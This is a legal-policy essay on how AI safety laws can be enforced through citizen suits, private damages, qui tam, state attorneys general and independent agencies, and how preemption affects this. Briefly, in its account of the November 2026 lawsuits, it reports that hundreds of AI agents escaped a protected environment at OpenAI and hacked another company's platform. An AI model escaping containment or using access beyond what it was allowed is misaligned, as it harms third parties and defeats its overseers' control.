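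A developer that skips its safety tests and causes no disaster looks a lot like the reckless driver. The Court said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), but not damages. To get one, the plaintiff would have to show how much one company's missing document adds to the risk. A chief executive's statement that AI has a 25% chance of going very badly isn't enough to show this, because it concerns the whole technology.

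Courts have occasionally let people sue over small risks when someone could measure them. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide because experts estimated that the rule would give two to four of its nearly half a million members skin cancer. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the risk from an unpublished safety framework.

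The missing information could be the injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing to seek information that they said the law required a lobbying group to disclose about its political spending. A hospital deciding which AI model to buy could similarly argue that it needed the developer's safety framework to choose. *TransUnion* narrows this argument by requiring that the lack of information had some adverse effect on the plaintiff, but a hospital could probably show this more easily than a curious citizen.

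| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | Likely result in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Greater risk of a catastrophe | Probably no standing, since no one can measure the added risk |
| Advocacy group | Money spent responding to the danger | Weak, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a group can't spend its way into standing |
| Business customer | No access to a document that it needs to choose a model | Plausible if the developer published nothing, weaker if it published a framework and ignored it |
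| Victim of an incident | Physical or financial harm | Strong, but only after the harm |

Even the hospital could lose its suit if the developer published late but before the hospital sued. The steel company in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) had failed for years to file public reports on its hazardous chemicals, and it filed them all after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because penalties paid to the Treasury wouldn't remedy its injury. Under a similar federal AI law, a developer could ignore a publication duty until someone sent a notice, then post the framework on day 59 of a 60-day notice period without paying anything.

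Congress can help a little. Justice Kennedy, whose vote helped make the majority in *Lujan*, wrote that Congress may recognize new injuries if it identifies the injury and connects it to the people it allows to sue. A federal bill could therefore give business customers and operators of critical infrastructure an express right to read a developer's framework, and explain in its findings why they need it. That should work better than letting "any person" sue.

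### State courts have looser rules

The federal standing test doesn't bind state courts. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *TransUnion*, suggested that winning might do the company little good because people could take the same claims to state court. If a company moves such a case to federal court and the plaintiff lacks standing there, the federal judge normally has to send it back. A federal AI bill should say that state courts can hear citizen suits, because a clause that mentions only federal courts might prevent them from doing so.

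State rules on who may sue vary. New York's courts often require an injury different from the general public's. Illinois has been more generous. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), its supreme court let a mother sue a theme park for taking her son's thumbprint without the consent required by the state's biometric privacy law, although she claimed no further harm.

California's Proposition 65 is an even closer model for AI. This 1986 ballot measure requires businesses to warn people about exposure to certain toxic chemicals. Anyone can sue "in the public interest" after giving 60 days' notice, even if they haven't been injured, and a successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the civil penalty.

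California's Unfair Competition Law offers a less certain route that requires no new legislation. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and courts have let private plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes that give them no right to sue. They can obtain injunctions but not damages or penalties. SB 53 doesn't expressly bar private suits, so someone could argue that failing to publish a framework is an unlawful practice that a court can order the developer to correct. A developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave all enforcement to the attorney general, and a court might agree.

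Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has also needed to show lost money or property. In a 2023 case doctors brought against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an association can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, as long as it isn't merely preparing to sue. This is much more generous than the federal rule.

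### The November 2026 suit against five AI companies

Four nonprofits are now relying on the Unfair Competition Law in a far more ambitious case. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, leads their legal team.

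Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The complaint says OpenAI didn't discover this until days later. It argues that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and it quotes their executives' warnings at length.

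According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. Those phrases resemble California's definition of a public nuisance. The plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work, the kind of loss the court accepted in the Aetna case.

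The nonprofits want an injunction and no money. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order they seek would stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

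The plaintiffs may well establish standing, but the remedy will be harder to win. A judge would have to decide, under a general consumer and competition statute, that an entire line of research is unlawful and then define which systems count as "more capable". Before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. A court would have far less to decide in a suit to make one company post a missing document, and a legislature can make that suit much easier to win by writing the duty into law.

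### Damages and rewards

People whom an AI system has already harmed don't need a citizen-suit clause to sue. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven suits against OpenAI in California's courts, with claims including wrongful death and product liability. The law firm Edelson (2026) described further suits over a shooting. Those suits allege that a safety team at OpenAI reviewed the shooter's account months earlier and urged the company's leaders to tell the police, and that the leaders overruled the team. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert law enforcement.

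No attorney general can stop these private suits, and the plaintiffs can demand internal records that a regulator may never have requested. A safety statute should expressly preserve these claims and state that complying with it is not a complete defense. It could also let a jury treat a violation as evidence of negligence.

But damages work badly for catastrophes, because they come after the harm and no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's stock registration documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

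Another option is to pay people to sue on the government's behalf, which lawyers call *qui tam*. Under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue a cheating contractor and keep 15–25% of the recovery if the Justice Department takes over the case, or 25–30% if it doesn't. This largely solves the standing problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2000 that the government can assign part of its claim to the person suing. An AI statute could likewise assign a share of civil penalties, though a court might treat a penalty differently from money stolen from the Treasury.

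The reward has to be large enough to justify suing. With a 30% share and a 40% chance of winning, a plaintiff could expect $120,000 from a $1 million case, which might not pay for the experts. The expected reward from a $90 million case, like the earlier example with daily penalties, would be $10.8 million.

A recent appeals ruling favored private plaintiffs in the long-running dispute over whether the False Claims Act's qui tam clause, which lets them sue for the United States, is constitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and others of overcharging Medicare. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed her case, reasoning that someone who sues for the United States acts as a federal officer and needs a proper appointment. Littler's *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Atlanta vacated that ruling on 1 September 2026.

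But the court left other constitutional objections undecided, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expected someone to take the case to the Supreme Court. A federal drafter who relied only on qui tam would take a considerable risk.

The False Claims Act also lets a hostile Justice Department ask a court to dismiss a private suit over the plaintiff's objection, and *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) set a low bar for the department's reasons. A bill could allow dismissal only when the case is baseless or would reveal secrets. But courts have often cited the government's control over these suits as a reason to hold them constitutional, so reducing that control would strengthen the constitutional challenge.

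A state can avoid the argument about federal appointments. California already lets workers sue their employers for labor-law penalties on the state's behalf, and in 2024 it raised the workers' share of those penalties from 25% to 35%.

### Congress turns to private suits when it distrusts the president

The political scientist Sean Farhang tested this idea in *The Litigation State* (2010). He notes that private parties brought 97% of the roughly 1.65 million suits enforcing federal statutes over a decade. He argues that Congress deliberately encouraged private suits, partly to get its laws enforced when it expected presidents to resist them.

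Farhang collected provisions from 1887 to 2004 that make private suits financially attractive, such as fee awards for winning plaintiffs and damages larger than the actual loss. In his statistical models, conflict between Congress and the president was a strong predictor of Congress passing more of them. Congress also passed more when Democrats controlled it, when the majority party faced a higher risk of losing seats, and when interest groups asked for them.

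He supports the numbers with a history of laws against job discrimination. In 1964, liberals wanted an agency with power to issue orders to employers. Republicans whose votes they needed distrusted the idea, so the final law relied on private suits, with legal fees for plaintiffs who won. Civil rights groups became strong supporters of this arrangement only later. A drafter could make the same case for private suits today to legislators who want some safety rules but fear a powerful AI regulator.

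The statistics can't prove that distrust caused the provisions. Divided government became common in the late 1960s, when public-interest law firms were growing and courts were becoming more open to them. No model can fully separate the effects of these changes. The findings also cover only what Congress chose, not how well it worked. Still, the findings make it plausible that a Democratic Congress would add private suits to an AI bill while President Trump is in office, if it can find a version he will sign or enough votes to override his veto.

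### The case against private suits

An attorney general can decide that a violation isn't worth a case, but a lawyer whose fee depends on winning has much less reason to let it go. In the earlier example, a developer took four days to report odd log entries. A sensible official would probably send only a warning letter, but a private lawyer might see an easy win.

Goldberg and Hansen give examples of what can happen when a law lets private parties sue. A federal law on unwanted calls and texts lets people recover up to $1,500 per call or text without proving harm. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One jury verdict under the law led to an award of about $925 million, which an appeals court later sent back for review. A self-described "tester" of disability access filed more than 600 suits against hotels over their websites without intending to stay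 at any of them. Companies often settle even weak cases because a defense can cost millions.

Illinois's biometric privacy law had similar trouble. In 2023 the state supreme court held that a company could be liable for every scan of an employee's fingerprint, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe over $17 billion. The legislature limited the damages the following year. A frontier AI law that allowed damages for each user of a noncompliant model could create even larger liability.

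Private suits can also lead to inconsistent rulings. One judge might decide that a framework's promise of "rigorous" testing required outside testers, and another that it didn't, leaving the developer to guess whether it needs them. A single enforcer can avoid this by publishing its interpretation and applying it to everyone. Small companies would have the most trouble defending such cases, which might leave the market to the largest developers.

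The most serious objection is that fear of liability could make companies disclose less. If a developer expected advocacy groups, competitors and class-action lawyers to search its safety framework for broken promises, it would make as few promises as it could. Its staff might also stop recording doubts about a model. The laws depend on candid disclosure, so private enforcement could make them less effective.

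Not every private plaintiff will want more safety, either. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users who say that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. Private plaintiffs also sued the same companies that year for developing AI too fast.

### A narrower right to sue

Most of these examples come from laws that offer damages without proof of harm, often through class actions. A citizen suit modeled on the Clean Water Act has neither feature. Goldberg and Hansen say that the 1995 reform of securities class actions, which required plaintiffs to identify the false statement and show actual loss, "largely worked". Although they add that lawyers then moved to other statutes, their account suggests that narrow drafting can control abuse.

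The simplest limit is to allow only injunctions. A plaintiff could get a court to order a developer to publish a framework, but could recover no money beyond legal costs, so a large class action would have nothing to collect. But a developer could wait for a notice before complying. A modest penalty for any breach that continues more than 30 days after notice would reduce that problem.

A bill can also limit private suits to **clear breaches**, which a judge can confirm without assessing the quality of a test. Examples are a missing framework, a framework that omits a required topic, or a model released without its risk summary. Only public officials could then sue over whether a developer's tests were good enough. This should remove most of the risk of inconsistent rulings and give developers less reason to weaken their promises. Sending every suit to one court would also help. Smaller developers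 could be exempt, since most of the duties don't apply to them.

This limit has a serious drawback, because a private plaintiff could do nothing about a developer that published an excellent framework and ignored it. Illinois's yearly audit offers a partial solution. A bill could let private plaintiffs sue when the auditor's published report finds a material breach that the developer hasn't fixed within 60 days. The auditor's finding would replace an argument between lawyers about what the framework meant. But this rule would also put pressure on auditors to soften their conclusions, especially since the developer chooses and pays them.

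**Fee limits**, both hourly and total, would discourage lawyers from dragging out a simple case. But many statutes award fees only to a "prevailing" party, and the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon* (2001) that plaintiffs don't prevail if the defendant gives in before a court rules. A developer could fight for a year, post its framework the day before the hearing and leave the plaintiff to pay its own lawyers. The Clean Air Act instead lets a judge award fees whenever "appropriate", and appeals courts have read similar wording to cover a suit that caused the defendant to comply. An AI bill should expressly allow fees in such cases. It can deter baseless suits by making a plaintiff pay the developer's fees if the claim was frivolous.

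A plaintiff friendly to the defendant could also abuse the right to sue by filing a weak case and settling it on easy terms. The Clean Water Act gives the Justice Department and the EPA 45 days to review a proposed settlement, but that is little protection when the officials reviewing it are the hostile ones. The bill should require public notice of any settlement and provide that it binds only the plaintiffs who signed it, unless a judge finds that it fully corrects the breach.

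## Keep states able to enforce when the federal government stops

A state attorney general avoids most of the problems that private plaintiffs face. The office can usually demand documents before it sues, and in state court it seldom has to prove that it was harmed itself. States are therefore the obvious substitute if the Justice Department stops enforcing an AI law, unless Congress takes that option away.

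States can keep enforcing AI safety rules in two ways when the federal government stops. California can enforce its own law, SB 53, even if federal officials oppose it, until Congress overrides it. California can also enforce a federal statute if Congress has authorized states to do so, but that authority does little if a federal agency can repeal the rule the state wants to enforce or a federal official can take over the state's case.

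### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules, while a federal ceiling prohibits stricter rules. Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a floor and distinguishes preemption from a moratorium, which pauses state authority without necessarily replacing it with a federal standard.

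Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. New York keeps its shorter deadline if the federal rule is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, developers everywhere have 15 days. That may be a small loss if federal officials enforce the rule. If they don't, New York can no longer sue under its own law, and unless Congress has authorized it to enforce the federal one, nobody will pursue a developer that never reports.

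The statute can prevent this without giving up uniformity. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims under state law, but said states could still provide damages for breaking duties that "parallel" the federal ones. An AI bill could likewise let states enact and enforce requirements identical to the federal ones. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, and states could enforce them even if a hostile Justice Department did not.

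### Predatory lending before the 2008 crisis

The mortgage market shows what can happen when federal rules limit how strict state rules can be. Starting in 1999, North Carolina, Georgia and other states passed laws against predatory lending that restricted terms such as large penalties for repaying a loan early. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, issued rules exempting those banks and their mortgage subsidiaries from most of these laws. It substituted a short standard that prohibited lending based mainly on a home's foreclosure value without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

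The OCC also claimed that states couldn't enforce even the laws that still applied to national banks. In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, asked several banks for lending data because he suspected that they charged minority borrowers more. The OCC and a banking trade group, the Clearing House Association, sued to stop him and won in the lower courts.

In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court reversed part of that result by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that a state suing a bank to enforce a valid state law is acting as an ordinary litigant. But the attorney general still could not issue his own subpoenas to national banks, because federal law reserves that kind of supervision to federal officials. New York could sue, but it could get the banks' records only through the court after it had filed a case. The ruling came four years after Spitzer's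 letters, and the housing market had already crashed.

Economists have used the 2004 rules as a natural experiment because the rules changed the law only for national banks and mattered only in states with predatory-lending laws. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani, 2017) compared counties where national banks had a large market share with counties where they had a small one, in states with and without such laws. A working version of the paper estimated that preemption raised annual lending by about 11% between 2004 and 2006. House prices and local employment also rose, then fell sharply.

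Two other studies suggest that some of the additional lending was worse. Di Maggio, Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar, in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), found that after the OCC acted, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws increased their lending with prepayment penalties relative to national banks elsewhere. In counties where those banks were strong, lenders still bound by state law responded by selling more loans with deferred repayment of principal, which the state laws didn't restrict. Lei Ding and colleagues (2012), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, found evidence that preemption also raised the risk of default on some of the national banks' loans.

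These comparisons can't rule out that national banks were expanding in those states for other reasons. The OCC's defenders pointed out that national banks made only a modest share of subprime loans, so preemption can't explain most of the crisis. The effect on competitors is probably the most relevant finding for AI, because a handful of developers watch each other closely. If a federal rule freed one of them from a testing duty, the others would have a reason to cut their voluntary testing.

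### What Congress changed in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act made federal consumer-finance law a floor in most respects and wrote the result of *Cuomo* into the statute. Section 1042 also lets state attorneys general enforce the act's own requirements, including its ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. A state must normally send its complaint to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before filing. The bureau may then join the case, move it to federal court, argue any point and appeal, but section 1042 gives it no power to stop the case.

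However, a state can enforce only the bureau's regulations against a national bank, not the statutory ban. A hostile bureau could therefore reduce state power over the largest banks by repealing regulations. An AI bill should let states enforce both the statute and the rules, and put the main duties in the statute.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew its broad 2022 interpretation of section 1042. The section remained law, but states lost the support of the agency's reading, and a defendant could argue for a narrower one. A drafter who wants states to be able to sue while a federal case is pending should say so in the law itself instead of leaving it to guidance.

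### How far states have filled the gap

States have taken over some cases that federal officials dropped in 2025. In February the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned its suit accusing Capital One of misleading savers about interest rates. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the bank over the same accounts in May. In August she sued the operator of the payment network Zelle over fraud on the network, five months after the bureau dropped a similar case.

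New York has one of the country's largest attorney general's offices, so these suits are poor evidence of what an average state could do. The bureau had already investigated and published its allegations, which made the cases much cheaper to continue. If a federal agency never opened an investigation, a state would have to find the violation itself.

In AI, the leading example is California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The suit concerns hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer, including the attack described in the nonprofits' complaint filed four days earlier. Bonta also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps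 News, 2026). Public nuisance is an old, general ground for suing, so a state can use it against an AI company without any AI statute.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If his account is accurate, even the attorney general of the developer's home state, with subpoena power, had to sue without knowing how many incidents there had been. A state that could sue but not issue subpoenas, like New York after *Cuomo*, would have known even less.

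### California's permission to regulate cars

The Clean Air Act sets only a minimum for some state standards, but it generally prohibits states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California may set its own if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states may then copy them. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it makes one of three findings, such as that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

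This arrangement worked for decades, but it depends on federal consent. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew part of a 2013 EPA waiver, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Late in Biden's term, the EPA granted waivers for rules on cleaner truck engines and on phasing out most new gasoline cars by 2035. By January 2025 opponents were challenging two waivers in court, and Mondaq's *State AG Updates* (2025) reports that 16 attorneys general and three cities applied to join the cases to defend them.

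Congress then bypassed both the EPA and the pending cases. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent federal rule by a simple majority in each chamber, with no filibuster in the Senate. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the waivers weren't rules of the kind the act covers, but the Senate voted to cancel them anyway. President Trump signed three resolutions against California's waivers on 12 June 2025. The act also prohibits an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form without a new law, so a future EPA may not be able to grant the waivers again.

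California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the procedure. One obstacle is the act's restriction on judicial review of what Congress does under it. Carmakers had a reason to plan around weaker standards from that day, whatever the courts decide. In July 2025 the EPA also proposed repealing its own greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Together, the two changes would leave carmakers with no federal or California limit.

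An AI law would have the same weakness if it let states regulate developers "with the approval of the Secretary of Commerce", or let them enforce federal duties only after a federal agency had certified them. A state's power should come directly from the statute. Congress could still repeal it, but opponents would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to produce a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to certain leftover money from a federal broadband program. The order also directed agencies to consider requiring states, as a condition of other grants, to sign a binding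 agreement not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money.

The grant condition matters most here because it would pay a state not to enforce its law. A governor or legislature that didn't want to repeal SB 53 could accept federal money and leave the law on the books unenforced. A state can protect itself by requiring a legislative vote before any official agrees to suspend enforcement in exchange for funding. The Constitution also limits federal grant conditions, which generally have to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the money.

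The administration was slow to carry out the order. WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary, reported on 22 June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline, by setting up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. Commerce had published neither its list nor the notice about broadband money, both due by 11 March. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't start work on a disclosure standard until Commerce had published the list, and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement was also late.

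The task force's first success came in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, where the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the law for now. WLF notes that the Justice Department relied on a private company that had already sued, and that it would have a harder time in cases it brought alone.

A federal suit against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 would need a legal basis. An executive order can't preempt a state statute by itself, and there is no federal frontier AI law for the state laws to conflict with. The Justice Department could argue that the state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge to the publication duties looks like a greater threat to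 the state laws. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain content. A developer could argue that having to describe its views on catastrophic risk is a similar kind of compelled speech.

Congress could block state AI laws with one vote, while the task force would need years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. Weaver, Cease and Kromm report in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* that 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that November to oppose a federal ban. More recent proposals are harder to dismiss because they offer states a federal safety law in return for preemption.

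### Who controls a state's suit under the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, released as a draft in June 2026, would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three state frontier laws most. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes these laws as "federalized" instead, because similar duties would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could enforce those duties.

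*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the preemption would reach much further. When deciding whether a federal statute displaces a state law, courts have often looked at the state law's effect rather than its wording. A state law regulating the sale of a model could therefore be displaced if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the model. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law on AI-generated child abuse material, and would also block stronger safety laws that states might otherwise pass before 2030. Suits like Bonta's would have a better chance of surviving, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability.

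Trahan's office presents shared enforcement as protection against a hostile enforcer, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and audit reports, and seek injunctions. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says they could seek civil penalties only "under certain circumstances". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the federal government could freeze and override any state suit at any time by filing its own.

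That report needs to be checked against the bill's enforcement clauses before anyone relies on it. The article doesn't quote the wording of the power, and neither the FAQ nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions it. The article also says the draft would leave the state frontier laws in force, which conflicts with the other accounts. Still, federal laws do sometimes limit state suits this way, and the details matter a lot.

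| Design | What federal officials can do to a state's suit | Result if they are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank section 1042 | Join it, move it to federal court and argue against the state | The state can continue |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Block new state suits against a company while a federal case against it is pending | A state that files first can continue, but later ones must wait |
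| The power reported in the Great American AI Act | Freeze and override it by filing a federal case | The state loses control even if it filed first |

Under the reported power, an attorney general who opposed the law could wait for California to sue, file a short complaint over the same violation, and leave it untouched for a year. Or the department could settle cheaply, as South Carolina's environmental agency did to protect Laidlaw from a citizen suit. Official records would show a federal case, making enforcement look more active than it was. States would also quickly learn that months spent preparing a suit could be wasted.

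There are fair reasons to give the federal government some priority. Two trials over one incident waste money and can produce conflicting orders, and a state might come across classified information about a cyberattack. A judge can solve most of these problems by combining the cases or sealing documents. If a bill gives a federal case priority, it should limit that priority the same way it does for citizen suits, so that a stalled case or a token settlement doesn't block the state.

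The statute should also send reports automatically to every state that can keep them secure. Under the draft, an attorney general who hasn't opted in before an incident might not learn of it. Attorneys general who support the rules should opt in on the first day, but access shouldn't depend on their remembering to do so.

### One national rule or several enforcers

The argument for one national rule begins with the burden of complying with different state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Frontier developers don't face one yet, because the three state laws are so similar that a company can mostly comply by following the strictest version of each duty, such as reporting every incident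 within 72 hours. But if a dozen states required different tests, safety staff would spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on the models. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* also observes that uneven enforcement between states makes it harder to adopt a single federal policy.

AI also crosses state borders, so when California makes a developer change a model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they can't vote in California. States acting alone will probably also enforce too little, a problem that gets less attention. California might spend several million dollars on a case but can recover at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, while the safety benefits go to the whole country and beyond. Each state therefore has a reason to let another one pay.

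The best argument for federal control is expertise. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law doesn't expressly authorize anyone to write detailed rules for auditors, whom developers choose and pay, so the audits could become a formality. He says California has no realistic way to make xAI publish more than a minimal safety framework. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards and license auditors. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with its current $15 million.

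Bullock concedes that the draft's value depends on whether federal officials want to do the work, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have the secretary appoint the center's director. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce it, the bill would be "just words on paper". Branch was talking about resources, but an unwilling staff would have the same effect.

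Having several enforcers makes it more likely that a rule will still be enforced if the federal government stops. If each of three attorneys general has a 40% chance of being willing to bring a case, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). The true figure is lower, since the same election can change several offices and companies can lobby all of them. But if each office also has a 20% chance of being overzealous, the chance that a developer faces at least one overzealous enforcer is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Adding enforcers also makes discretion worth less, because a sensible official's decision to send a warning letter doesn't stop another office from suing.

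For frontier safety, one set of duties with several enforcers looks better than fifty sets of rules or a single enforcer. It gives companies most of the savings they want from uniformity. Enforcers could still interpret the duties inconsistently, so a bill could let the federal agency publish binding guidance on what the duties mean, as long as the guidance can't weaken the statute's minimum requirements. States would give up the power to pass stronger development rules, which may be a serious loss if the technology becomes much more dangerous within a few years.

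### What state enforcers lack

Few people in any state government can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound. Bullock writes that Illinois, "on its best day", has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for complex interstate regulation. A hostile federal government can make this worse by refusing to share its experts or incident data with states.

States can partly solve the problem by working together. In 2012, 49 attorneys general and the federal government reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers over foreclosure abuses. A similar group could hire a few AI evaluators and share their findings, so that each state wouldn't need its own. A bill can help by expressly allowing states to exchange confidential reports and use penalties to pay outside experts. Pooling works less well for urgent problems, because dozens of offices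 with different politics have to agree on a strategy.

State attorneys general can also choose not to enforce the law. Some will share the federal government's view of it, and others will be preparing to run for governor in a state where AI companies are large employers and donors. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order state officials to administer a federal program, so a federal bill can only authorize them to act. This is a good reason to let every state where people use a model enforce the law. An injured customer in Minnesota should have an attorney general who can sue, even if most of the developer's staff is in California.

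### Wording for a federal bill

The following clause combines the protections above:

> A State attorney general may bring a civil action in State or federal court to enforce this Act and any rule under it, and may investigate suspected violations. The State shall send the Attorney General of the United States a copy of its complaint. The Attorney General of the United States may join the action and be heard, but may not stay, dismiss, settle or release the State's claims. A State may also enact and enforce requirements identical to those of this Act.

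The third sentence would prevent a repeat of the TikTok letters, in which the only official who could enforce a law gave up the government's claims. It also carries some constitutional risk, because in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court worried that a federal gun law put state officials in charge of executing it without meaningful control by the president. Unlike that law, this clause lets state officials act without requiring them to, and states have enforced federal consumer law for years. But a president who wanted to stop a state suit might still make the *Printz* argument.

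The last sentence of the clause guards against that. When a state sues under its own statute, it isn't executing federal law, even if the two texts match word for word. States would need to pass those statutes before federal enforcement stopped, since passing one afterward could take a year or more. The bill should also reduce a penalty by whatever the company has already paid to another government for the same violation, unless the earlier settlement was a token one. Otherwise, fifty states could each impose the maximum penalty on a developer that published one document late.

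## Choose an enforcer that is hard to disable

State attorneys general can enforce a rule when federal officials stop doing so, but few have staff who can judge a developer's safety tests. Federal proposals therefore tend to give that work to a specialist body. Legislators who expect a hostile president have traditionally tried to make such bodies independent, but since June 2026 they have had fewer ways to do it.

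### What independence consists of

When lawyers call a federal agency independent, they usually mean that the president can dismiss its leaders only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. This removal protection matters because officials who can lose their jobs over a case will hesitate to bring it.

If one politician appoints all of an enforcer's leaders, they may share that politician's hostility from the start. Staggered fixed terms slow down a new government that wants to replace everyone. The enforcer also needs funding that its opponents can't withhold. It needs the power to sue in its own name, since most federal agencies have to rely on the Justice Department to go to court for them. It also needs the power to compel evidence, or it will know little more than what developers choose to publish.

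### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves to Congress

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he didn't accuse them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

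On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled the 1935 case. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on his behalf. An agency exercises that power whenever it carries out Congress's commands against private parties. Roberts said the FTC does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house, or sues in federal court. An AI regulator would probably need to do at least one of these.

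Roberts also defended the result as good government, arguing that agencies outside the president's control tend to become more obedient to Congress instead, and that voters can't tell whom to blame. That argument has some weight for anyone who accepts that elections should change enforcement priorities. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice, dating to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

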